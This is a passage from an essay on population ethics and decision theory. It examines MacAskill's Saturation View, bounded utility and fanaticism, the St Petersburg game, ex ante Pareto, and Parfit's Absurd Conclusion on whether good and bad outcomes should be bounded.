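Others think variety matters for a different reason. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill to argue that people develop their powers by meeting others unlike themselves, and that a society finds out which lives are worth living by letting people try different ones. On this account, variety helps create value but is not valuable in itself. If that is right, there is a good practical reason to keep the future varied, but no longer any reason to think value levels off. Once people had found out what was worth having, another good life would add as much as the one before.

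### What a copy is worth

On the Saturation View, an exact copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the original, and so does a copy with one background colour changed. The loss from repetition becomes large only after a great many repetitions, and trivial differences between the copies do not prevent it. MacAskill contrasts this with a theory on which two exactly identical experiences are one experience, so that an exact copy adds nothing while a copy with one background colour changed adds full value.

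Tobias Häberli still finds it hard to accept that a deep, meaningful and happy life adds almost no value if enough people elsewhere have had similar experiences, even though it is just as good for the person who lives it. A reader of Forethought's short version of *The Saturation View* gives a more extreme example. If bliss is already common and nobody has ever tasted anything like a particular sweet, one person's first taste of it outweighs any number of additional lives of perfect bliss. The toy function has the same implication. If a type already holds a million units of welfare, all further additions to it are worth less than 0.000001 in total. A thousandth of a unit in an unused type is worth about 0.001, roughly a thousand times as much.

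MacAskill defends the view by arguing that such cases require astronomical numbers of near-copies, where intuitions may be unreliable. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous numbers. This seems right, and it leaves supporters of the view to choose between two strange results about very large populations.

### Why barely good lives cannot fill the landscape

In the toy grid, a world with 10⁴⁹ people of each outer type, all at a welfare of 10, has a value very close to 9. Making everyone slightly better off and adding 10¹⁰⁰ people at a welfare of 0.001 improves this world a little. In the next step of Ng's argument, everyone is moved to the same barely good level. But a world with only barely good experiences contains value only in the central cell, so its total value stays below 1. The argument fails at this step because equalising welfare also removes the variety.

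All of this depends on an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement: the most value that barely good experiences can produce is less than the most that better ones can produce. He defends it in two ways. First, he says we should draw the landscape so that the theory matches our considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Second, a future containing nothing truly wonderful seems to him far from the best possible, however varied it is.

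The other defence is that barely good lives are less varied than better ones. The range of barely positive welfare levels is tiny compared with the range above it, so it should contain less variety. This argument is weak because the draft excludes welfare from an experience's type, so a narrow range of welfare could still include many types. MacAskill's second consideration is better. A bicycle ride can be arbitrarily close to neutral, but creative insight and the experience of the sublime cannot, and he sees no reason to expect many types that exist only in a barely good form. Lammens replies that barely good lives might be at least as diverse as excellent ones, and that the assumption that they are less varied looks ad hoc.

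To protect populations of ordinary size, the assumption must also be much stronger than its wording suggests. Suppose the landscape has 10²⁴ distinct, equally important forms of experience, each lasting a second. Ten billion excellent lives of 80 years contain about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds, so they can fill at most one forty-thousandth of the landscape. If barely good experiences could fill a larger share than that, some population with only such experiences would be better than the ten billion excellent lives. In the toy grid, the share for barely good experiences is one ninth. The universal form of the Repugnant Conclusion would still be false, but it is also false on the variable value views that Spears and Stefánsson calibrated.

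If the units are experiences, the view can also imply the Repugnant Conclusion for "rollercoaster" lives, in which wonderful and terrible experiences nearly cancel out. A large population of such lives can cover the whole range of good experiences. If their suffering is all of one kind, it covers little of the range of bad ones and so counts for little. MacAskill accepts this implication but doesn't find it repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

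### Where the ceiling comes from and how high it is

Two separate assumptions together put an upper limit on the value of a world. Each point in the landscape can hold only so much value, and these limits add up to a finite total. The second assumption requires either that the space of types is finite or that the limits shrink fast enough across an infinite space. In the words of the short version, there is "only so much experiential terrain to illuminate". MacAskill regards this as some independent reason for a bound, and he uses the bound to avoid fanaticism, since beyond some point a larger prize can only add more of the same.

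He does not calculate the limit, but he expects that getting close to it would take "trillions of trillions" of different forms of life or experience, which is at least 10²⁴. Suppose, very conservatively, that each form can add no more than a single one-second experience at full weight. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds, so the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁴ lives, or 50,000 times the number of people alive now. If value approaches this limit along the toy curve, and the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives is spread evenly over the landscape, those lives keep four fifths of their value. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is then worth 8 × 10¹¹ lives, or 100 times the present population, compared with 125 times on the total view.

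MacAskill's own assumptions are far more generous. In one of his examples, a type reaches half its limit only after 10³⁶ copies. If each of 10²⁴ forms of life could hold the value of 10³⁶ lives, the ceiling would be 10⁶⁰ lives, far above the 10⁴⁵ simulated lives of Bostrom's supercluster. MacAskill also suggests saturation functions that are almost linear over most of their range, including one that is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line halfway to its limit. He expects the total view to be approximately correct for small or varied populations, much as Newtonian mechanics is at everyday speeds.

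The Saturation View can therefore greatly reduce the value of a large, uniform future, but it does very little to reduce the value of a large, varied one. If the 10⁴⁵ simulated lives were all copies of one life, they would be worth no more than the maximum for that type and its neighbours, about 10³⁶ lives on the generous assumption. In the short version, diminishing returns set in much earlier, with repetition becoming increasingly less valuable for an experience that has already occurred millions of times. If a neighbourhood could hold only a few million lives' worth of value, the same uniform future would be worth less than a thousandth of the present population.

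However, an early bend would not favour people alive today. Ordinary human pleasures, such as eating when hungry, have already occurred far more than millions of times, so more of them would add little value. New kinds of mind having new kinds of experience would add much more. Extending the lives of people alive now might therefore count for less, unless it gave them experiences that nobody had had before.

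MacAskill similarly concludes that a future of joyful and diverse lives, all derived from human ones, might still reach only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out the kinds of experience that alien or artificial minds could have. Only a narrow range of futures would then come close to the best possible, and the difference in value between two futures in which humanity survives could be as large as the difference between survival and extinction.

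### Why a ceiling and not a logarithm

A preference for variety requires only that each repetition add less value than the last. A logarithmic function meets this requirement without having an upper limit, as the first table shows. In a comment on the short version, another reader asked MacAskill what justifies a hard limit, and suggested that a new happy person would always be welcome from an impartial point of view, however many similar people there were. MacAskill does not address the question in his published replies.

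The draft begins to answer this by calling it plausible that no number of copies of one excellent experience could be better than some excellent and highly varied world. That requires a ceiling on the value of each type, because if value grows logarithmically, enough copies would outweigh the variety. But to outweigh a world with three units of welfare in each of a million types, a single type would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ units. Someone who feels that copies could never make up for the loss of variety can therefore accept the logarithm and still be right about every world that could physically exist.

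A commenter on *The Saturation View* at the Effective Altruism Forum points out that capping the value of each type doesn't cap the total value, because the number of types might be unlimited. If the right computation is enough for conscious experience, and computations can be arbitrarily complicated, there may be no limit to the number of different good experiences. A world of complicated lives, each barely worth living, could then keep gaining value as it grew. The formal statement of the view rules this out by requiring a finite total. This requirement implies that, beyond some point, new experiences either closely resemble old ones or are worth hardly anything, and MacAskill offers no separate argument for that.

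The Cosmos Institute criticises the landscape because it requires a theorist to decide in advance how similar two experiences are and how much each can contribute, although people have yet to discover many of the lives in question. The institute cites Karl Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate today what people will only learn tomorrow. This criticism undermines estimates of where the bound lies, since a figure such as 10²⁴ includes forms of life that nobody has yet imagined. It is not an objection to having a bound, and it applies to any theory that ranks possible futures.

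### How far the bound is principled

The Saturation View has a better claim to independent support than the variable value views do. The judgement about Variety and Homogeneity compares two populations of the same size, so it doesn't depend on wanting to keep future people from outweighing the present. But it supports only diminishing returns to repetition. MacAskill writes that one can understand the additional structure as "motivated by the aim to produce an axiology with desirable properties", and he treats it as an open question whether similarity or some other independent notion can support the mathematics. The argument for variety also doesn't establish where the limit lies, and the draft and the short version suggest quite different points at which repetition begins to matter.

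In cases it was not designed for, the view improves on Ng's rule in one respect, because adding a good experience always makes the world better and adding a bad one always makes it worse, whatever the average. By Ng's argument, the view must give up the preference for equality as a result. One reader worried that, once many people have moderately good lives, the view would favour giving extra resources to a single tycoon, whose way of life is new. MacAskill replies that this can happen only if the tycoon's life differs in kind, since welfare is not part of an experience's type, and that inequality is never good when variety is held fixed. His reply does not hold for every version he describes. In some versions, better experiences reach further across the landscape of experience types, so concentrating welfare in one of two similar experiences can cover more of it than sharing the welfare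 equally.

The choice of units also causes problems. If whole lives are the units, the view favours helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the latter are worse off and would gain more. MacAskill regards this as a major reason to use experiences. But if experiences are the units, adding a life worth living can make the world worse. Suppose a new person has 100 units of a joy that already totals 999 units and one unit of a pain nobody has felt before. With the toy function, the joy adds less than 0.0001 and the pain subtracts 0.5.

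## Bounded utility and gambles on enormous outcomes

The Saturation View limits how good an outcome can be. The alternative is to limit only an outcome's utility. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks gambles by expected utility, which is calculated like expected value but with each outcome's utility in place of its value.

Suppose the choice is between ten billion excellent lives for certain and a 40 percent chance of a trillion, with nobody living if the gamble fails. Someone who applies Ng's rule with the limit of 14.4 billion average lives would refuse the gamble, because the rule makes a trillion lives only twice as good as ten billion. Someone else, with bounded utility but unbounded value, may think a trillion lives are a hundred times as good and still refuse, because they won't run a 60 percent risk of losing everything, however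 large the prize.

When no risk is involved, this person still agrees with the total view. They therefore avoid the objections about adding happy people that variable value views face, but they have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) notes that some philosophers, including John Broome, doubt that "how much better" has a clear meaning apart from choices between gambles. If these philosophers are right, it is hard to say what the claim about value adds to the claim about utility.

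### Why a bound blocks fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting the smaller value for certain.

A bound on utility prevents arbitrarily small chances of enormous outcomes from outweighing a guaranteed good outcome. If two options lead to the same results unless an event of probability p occurs, their expected utilities can differ by at most p times the gap between the highest and lowest possible utility. On a scale from 0, when nobody lives, up to 1, an event with a probability of one in a million cannot shift the comparison by more than a millionth. A guaranteed outcome with a utility of 0.1 is therefore better than any gamble that has less than a 10 percent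 chance of success and yields 0 otherwise, however large the prize.

How much this helps in practice depends on how high the bound is. Suppose utility is proportional to the number of lives up to a cap of 10⁴⁵, roughly the number of simulated lives that Bostrom's supercluster could hold over a billion years. A one-in-10³⁰ chance of reaching the cap then counts for as much as 10¹⁵ certain lives, or 125,000 times the present population. Someone with this utility function is not a fanatic by Wilkinson's definition but would act like one in most choices anybody could face.

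Ordinary caution about risk does not block fanaticism if utility has no upper limit, as with a logarithmic function. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents caution by giving less weight to the probability of better results, rather than by bending the utility function. On her theory, a gamble that yields a prize of utility u with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has value r(p) × u, where r(p) is a weight above zero. Beckstead and Thomas note that this product also grows without limit unless u is bounded.

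One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome has a tiny probability if described in enough detail, so the rule might ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores only the extreme results of each gamble. Even under this version, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls a trillionth of a percent short of the threshold is no better than a chance barely above it of creating a single life. Bounded utility avoids this abrupt change because it weights every outcome in proportion to its probability.

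### The St Petersburg game

The main independent argument for a bound comes from a game that Bernoulli described in 1713. In its modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance that it takes n flips is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ, so each possible number of flips adds one unit to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

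*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) recounts the early replies. Nicolaus thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra money matters less to people the more they have, which makes the expected utility of the original game finite. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that, as long as utility has no upper limit, one can choose prizes that grow fast enough to make the expected utility infinite again. If utility is the natural logarithm of money, prizes of e raised to the power 2ⁿ are enough.

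A cap on utility makes the game's expected value finite. Suppose the prizes are lives and utility stops rising at 2³³ lives, about 8.6 billion. The first 33 possible lengths of the game then contribute one life each to the expected value, and all the longer ones together contribute one more, so playing the game is worth 34 lives.

Nobody will ever offer such a game, but uncertainty about the size of the future population can have the same structure. If the probability that at least 10ⁿ people will ever live falls by less than a factor of ten each time n rises by one, the expected number of people is infinite.

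The game is then an example of the problem Mogensen described, a gamble that is better than every one of its own prizes. Kosonen describes how to exploit this, in an argument she credits to the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Someone owns a ticket to a slightly better game, which gives one extra happy life at every length. Once that game is over, they will give up their prize and pay $100 for a ticket to the ordinary game, since any prize is finite. They can foresee this, and they prefer the better game to the ordinary game minus $100. So they pay $50 at the start to receive no further offers, although they could have kept the ticket they already owned for free by refusing every offer.

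### The axioms and what it costs to deny them

Philosophers call a sequence of trades like this a money pump, and they use such sequences to defend the axioms that imply expected utility theory. The first four principles in the table are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, as Kosonen gives them. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the last two.

| Principle | In words | Cost of denying it |
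|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. | Some choices have no answer, and a series of permissible swaps can leave a person worse off than at the start. |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | A person may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and pay for each swap until they are back where they began. |
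| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, with the rest of the gamble unchanged. | A person may choose a plan and want to abandon it partway, having learned nothing they had not allowed for. |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y, and Y than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse. | Some goods or harms matter so much that any chance of them, however small, settles the choice. |
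| Outcome-outcome dominance | If one gamble turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. | A person may turn down an option that could not possibly have turned out worse. |
| Prospect-outcome dominance | If a gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is better than the other. | A person is open to the $50 money pump. |

Utility can satisfy all six principles without a limit if gambles have only finitely many possible results, but it must have a limit if the principles also cover gambles like the St Petersburg game. Suppose utility has no upper limit. The game is at least as good as a version that pays nothing after n flips, which has an expected utility of n. Because n can be any number, the full game is better than any single outcome. Continuity requires that some small chance of playing, with nothing otherwise, be worse than a certain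 outcome with a utility of 1. But a one-in-a-million chance of playing is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of the version that pays nothing after two million flips, which has an expected utility of 2. The same reasoning works for any chance, however small, so Continuity fails. Beckstead and Thomas trace this conflict back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

The axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences, also require utility to be bounded. One of them, the Sure Thing Principle, says that if a person would not prefer X to Y after learning that an event had happened, and would not after learning that it had not happened, then they do not prefer X to Y now. Savage's full set of axioms extends this principle from two possibilities to infinitely many. The owner of the St Petersburg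 ticket violates the extended principle, because they prefer the better game beforehand but would rather have a ticket to the ordinary game after learning what the better game paid, whatever the amount. Kosonen reports that Russell and Isaacs have shown that fanaticism also violates a version of Independence for mixtures of infinitely many gambles.

It is consistent to want unbounded utility, keep all these principles for gambles with finitely many results, and reject their extension to infinitely many. But someone who does this needs to explain why a principle that seems right for a million possible results should fail for infinitely many, and to find another way to choose when the size of the future is uncertain in the way described above.

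### Fifty thousand good trades

The strongest argument against bounds starts from trades that look obviously good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving ten years, then for one with a 0.999² probability of giving 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket with a probability of about 2 in 10²² of giving 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

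The table follows the trades for someone whose utility is 1 − e^(−years/100), which can never exceed 1.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 0.996 |
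| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in 10²² | about 2 × 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

This person accepts three trades and refuses the fourth, because another tenfold increase would add less than 0.00005 to the utility of success, too little to justify a 0.1 percent reduction in its probability. If the curve bent at 10⁴⁵ years instead of 100, they would accept 46 trades and stop with a 95.5 percent chance of success, so even an extremely high bound avoids the disastrous ending.

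Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. A reckless theory is fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. A timid theory, such as one with bounded utility, implies that for some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a slight fall in probability. A non-transitive theory can hold that each trade in a series is an improvement even though the last gamble is worse than the first. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Slight falls can then be chained together from certainty down to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

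Any smooth bounded function gives a stopping point, but it may seem arbitrary to refuse the fourth trade after accepting three that look just like it. Forethought claims that the Saturation View gives a principled stopping point, reached when the only way to get ten times the welfare is to add more experiences like those that already exist in abundance. This explains why the later trades are worse, which a bare limit on utility does not. But the explanation applies to whole worlds, and it gives only a rough idea of which trade should be the last because nobody knows how many kinds of good experience are possible.

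### What timid theories have to accept

Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against the reply that refusing one of the devil's trades may seem acceptable because the payoff is already enormous and even a small risk of losing it is serious. A raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Its organisers redesign it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. A further redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it goes wrong. Each redesign seems clearly better than the last, because it saves ten times as many people in almost every winning case and one fewer in the rest.

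After 1,000 redesigns, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each redesign is an improvement, then by transitivity the final raffle is better than the original 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A theory that ranks the original at least as high must deny that at least one redesign is an improvement, as bounded utility does when its bound on the value of lives saved is low enough. Reluctance to risk a near-certain good cannot explain the denial, because the original raffle had only a 10 percent chance of saving anyone.

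Kosonen gives a simpler example. If a fair coin lands heads, one option creates a vast number of happy lives and the other creates far more. If it lands tails, the first option gives one person a headache and the second gives two people a headache. When the value of both populations is close to the limit, the extra happy lives add so little that avoiding the second headache makes the first option better. This seems wrong. But it happens only if the smaller population is already so large that the extra lives are worth less than a headache, so the example is a stronger objection to low bounds than to high ones.

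### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, that the donation makes the research succeed and lets infinitely many blissful lives exist. His own intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

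These studies are good evidence against ignoring small probabilities, but bounded utility does not ignore them. It gives a one-in-a-million chance exactly one-millionth the weight of a certainty, and differs from fanaticism only in how much value it assigns to the outcome.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanatical gambles because nobody lives long enough for them to pay off on average. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and that a policy of taking such gambles will succeed if enough of them follow it. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, however, 10⁴⁵ people who each took a billion gambles would have only about one chance in 10⁴⁶ of a single success. The reply works only if there are vastly more decision-makers than that, though Wilkinson considers it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many.

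He concedes that someone might reject the spectrum argument, as philosophers call arguments like the devil's trades, and think little is lost by doing so. He therefore also argues that anyone who denies fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide. Their rankings will also depend, he argues, on remote events that no choice affects, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Bounded utility does rank such pairs inconsistently. A bounded function that is nearly straight at first may approve a 51 percent chance of doubling a small total and refuse the same chance of doubling a large one. But a bound is meant to treat large amounts differently from small ones, so this is hardly a further objection. The dependence on remote events is more serious, because it makes the importance of people alive now vary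 with facts that seem irrelevant.

Fanaticism leads to even stranger choices if infinite payoffs are possible. An infinite payoff is better than any finite one, so a fanatic will prefer any chance of it, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain infinite value is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue even as they became more certain that it was hopeless.

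### The conflict with ex ante Pareto

The main objection to bounded utility concerns the people whose welfare makes up the total. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that an option is better if, judged beforehand by each person's chances, it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

Let utility be v(T) = 1 − e^(−T/B), where T is total welfare and B determines how early the curve bends. Suppose total welfare now equals B, so current utility is 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. A gamble doubles everyone's welfare with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise reduces it to zero. Its expected utility is only 0.51 × (1 − e⁻²), or 0.44, even though it raises each person's expected welfare by 2 percent. The gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of doubling exceeded 73 percent. If the chance of winning were below 63 percent, no gain in welfare, however large, would justify the gamble.

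Many people would refuse this gamble for themselves because of the 49 percent risk of losing everything, so it may be no better for them in prospect, even though it raises their expected welfare. This objection is fair, but a modified example avoids it. Suppose everyone has a fatal disease. One policy uses the available medicine to save half of them, chosen by lottery. The other is an experimental treatment with a 51 percent chance of saving everyone and a 49 percent chance of saving nobody. If saving everyone gives a total welfare of 2B, the lottery has a utility of 0.63 and the treatment 0.44, as before. Yet each person has a 50 percent chance of living with the lottery and 51 percent with the treatment, and would gain the same life either way. The treatment is therefore better for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk.

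The function favours the lottery even when humanity's survival is not at stake. With this v, adding a fixed amount of welfare to every outcome leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so the function would still choose the lottery if a large healthy population also existed in every outcome. A defender of the lottery could reasonably say that it guarantees humanity's survival, and that extinction would be a loss beyond the losses to individuals, but that is not why the function favours it.

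The conflict follows from a general theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person's preferences and society's preferences all follow expected utility theory, and society respects ex ante Pareto, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The function v bends as total welfare grows, so it is not such a sum. Bounding each person's utility instead would make bounded social utility consistent with ex ante Pareto for a fixed population. But a sum of bounded utilities still grows without limit as the number of people increases, so this would not limit the weight of a very large future population. Kosonen proves a corresponding result, that the total view combined with a decision theory that bounds utility sometimes recommends options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

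Giving up part of expected utility theory does not help much. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel reports that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and outcome-outcome dominance already require ranking policies by a sum of individual utilities. Relaxing Pareto slightly does not help either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) proves that if a society violates Pareto by at most a fixed amount, its utility never differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by more than half that amount. If there is no limit to how well off people can be, the weighted sum is unbounded, so a bounded function must violate Pareto by ever larger amounts.

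The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto itself, which some philosophers and economists do on independent grounds. Philippe Mongin (2016) argues that agreement carries no authority when people agree for different reasons. For example, two people may favour a policy because they hold different false beliefs about what it will do. His argument does not apply to the disease case, where everyone agrees about the probabilities and wants the same thing.

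Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a problem that does apply. She argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe the person. "The first person whom the lottery will pick" is certain to live if the lottery goes ahead, but has only a 51 percent chance with the treatment. Under that description, the treatment is not better for everyone, so the ex ante Pareto principle needs a rule about which descriptions count. But most people would want to count only descriptions by which people could recognise themselves beforehand, and then the conflict returns.

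Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* explains that, by Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who builds a preference for equality into the ranking must also choose between rationality and Pareto. Anyone who has already given up Pareto for equality (or for variety, as supporters of the Saturation View have) loses less by accepting a bound. But they violate Pareto to get a more equal or more varied world, whereas bounded utility makes everyone's prospects worse in the disease case only because the value it assigns rises more slowly than total wellbeing.

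### What the axioms leave open

Bounded utility meets the first condition for a principled bound better than variable value views or the Saturation View do, because the axioms apply equally to a person's decisions about money or years of life. It has difficulty with the third condition because it conflicts with Pareto.

It fails the second condition almost completely, since the axioms do not determine the height of the bound, as Mogensen noted. One could try to find the height by asking people which gambles they would accept on humanity's behalf. With v as above, each answer corresponds to a particular B. The last column of the table gives the most utility that future people could add, as a multiple of the utility of present welfare alone.

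| B, as a multiple of present welfare | Lowest chance at which doubling welfare is worth the risk of losing it all | Lowest chance at which any prize is worth that risk | Most that all future people could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.2% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 25 | 51.0% | 3.9% | 24.5 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 1.0% | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 50.02% | 0.1% | 999.5 |

The more a bounded value function protects people alive today, the more it conflicts with Pareto. Someone who would take the 51 percent gamble needs a B of at least about 25 times present welfare, and future people can then count for more than 24 times as much as everyone alive now. Ensuring that future people never count for more than present people requires refusing to risk present welfare for a doubling unless the chance of success is at least two in three. Few people have a settled view about such a gamble, and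 expected utility theory permits either answer.

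## Whether suffering should be bounded too

In the last section's gambles, the worst outcome was that nobody lived. A large future could also contain a great deal of suffering, so anyone who limits how good an outcome can be has to decide whether there is also a limit to how bad it can be. Derek Parfit considered a limit only on how good an outcome can be, but gave it up because of its implications.

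### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered a theory on which extra good lives add value only up to a limit within any one period. He thought most people who accept such a limit would say that the world's several billion people had, in practice, already reached it. To test whether suffering has a limit too, he imagined two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. If extra suffering stops mattering beyond a low enough limit, the first hell could be worse, even though the second contains nearly a million times as much agony. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and held that each extra person in agony makes things worse by the same amount, however many others are already suffering.

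These two claims have an implausible implication when combined. Suppose nearly everyone in some future population lives far better than people do today, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. If ten billion of these people live in each of many centuries, every century is very good. If they all live in one century, on many Earth-like planets, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the bad lives keep adding up, and the century is worse than one with no people. Parfit named this the Absurd Conclusion, because the two futures contain the same lives and differ only in when people live them.

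Bostrom estimates that ten billion biological people could live around each of 10¹³ stars, for a total of 10²³ people, of whom 10¹³ would have the disease. Suppose the good lives in any century can count for at most ten billion, and a bad life is as bad as a good life is good. If everyone lives in the same century, the outcome is worth 10¹⁰ − 10¹³, or about minus ten trillion lives. If ten billion people live in each century, it is worth almost 10²³.

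Applying the limit to everyone who ever lives, as Ng and Sider do, would avoid the odd role of timing. But Beard and Kaczmarek show in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that a similar problem remains. If the total value of good lives has a limit and the total disvalue of bad lives does not, adding more groups with the same mix of lives to a very good population can make it worse, and eventually very bad. For example, life on Earth could be good overall even if life on many planets just like it would be bad overall.

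Rank discounting has the same implication, even though its weights have a finite sum, because the worst-off people take the first places, which have the most weight. With a critical level of zero and the β that halves a person's weight after eight billion places, the lives of people with the disease outweigh any number of good lives once more than eight billion people have it.

Parfit kept the claim that the badness of suffering has no limit and dropped the limit on the value of good lives. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his later statement of this position, the Simple View, which holds that every life worth living is good in itself and that the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. He considered other ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, such as a level of welfare below which extra lives add nothing, or a ranking on which no number of mediocre lives is as good as one blissful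 life. Neither limits the value of excellent lives, so neither reduces the weight of a large, flourishing future.

### Two ways to combine good and bad

Parfit's argument assumes that we count good and bad lives separately. He wrote that the badness of suffering in a life not worth living "cannot be reduced by the fact that other people are happy". Someone who rejects this assumption could subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what is left.

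Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call these two methods separate and joint aggregation. Their essay asks how easily the future could come close to the best that is feasible, and they illustrate the difference with a choice between 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, and 5 units of good with no bad. With the toy function v(x) = x/(1 + x), where one unit of good is enough to get halfway to the limit, the calculation is:

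- **Joint:** v(10 − 1) = 9/10 = 0.90, against v(5) = 5/6 = 0.83. The mixed outcome is better.
- **Separate:** v(10) − v(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, against 0.83. The outcome with no bad is better.

The table extends the comparison to larger worlds. On the joint method, a negative net balance is as bad as a positive balance of the same size is good. In the last column, the value of goods has a limit but the disvalue of bads does not, as in Parfit's theory.

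| Goods and bads, in units | Joint | Separate, both bounded | Separate, only goods bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.999 | 0.009 | −99 |
| 1,000,000 and 1 | just under 1 | 0.50 | just under 0 |
| 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 | 0.50 | just over 0 | −999,999 |

### Bounding good and bad separately

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation the more natural method. Its ranking of 5 goods above 10 goods and 1 bad is also easy to accept, since many people would give up a lot of happiness to prevent a smaller amount of agony. But if a civilisation keeps ten units of good for every unit of bad, its value peaks at 0.52, at about three units of good, and then falls towards zero as it grows. With equal limits on good and bad, the value never drops below zero, so this is milder than the Absurd Conclusion. Still, past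 the peak, every further region with the same favourable mix makes the world worse.

At cosmic scale, a tiny share of suffering can greatly reduce a civilisation's value. Suppose a flourishing society in one solar system gets halfway to the limit on good, and an equally large and terrible society gets halfway to the limit on bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, that is 2 × 10²¹ stars. A civilisation that fills all of them with flourishing except for one solar system's worth of suffering loses half of the value it could have had, as in the fourth row of the table. No amount of extra good can make up the loss, because the good side has almost reached its limit.

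How demanding this is depends on what counts as a bad. If every episode of intense suffering counts, then even populations of happy people contain vast amounts of it. Parfit noticed that if only goods are limited, ten billion people living as we do would then be better than some much larger population with far better lives. He called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He replied that suffering within an extra life worth living is compensated, and does not count against creating that life. Only lives worse than nothing would then count as bads, and a future with almost no such lives is at least conceivable. This reply lets goods offset bads within a life but not between lives. MacAskill cannot easily use it for the Saturation View, since he prefers single experiences to whole lives as the units.

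### Netting first

Joint aggregation handles Parfit's case well. If good outweighs bad in a small world, it also does so in a larger world with the same mix, and the larger world is better. The problem arises when good and bad nearly balance. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, and one flourishing society around a single star. Because the galaxies cancel out, the whole has the value of that one society, which may be more than half that of the best feasible future. Replacing that society with a terrible one would make the whole universe far worse than extinction.

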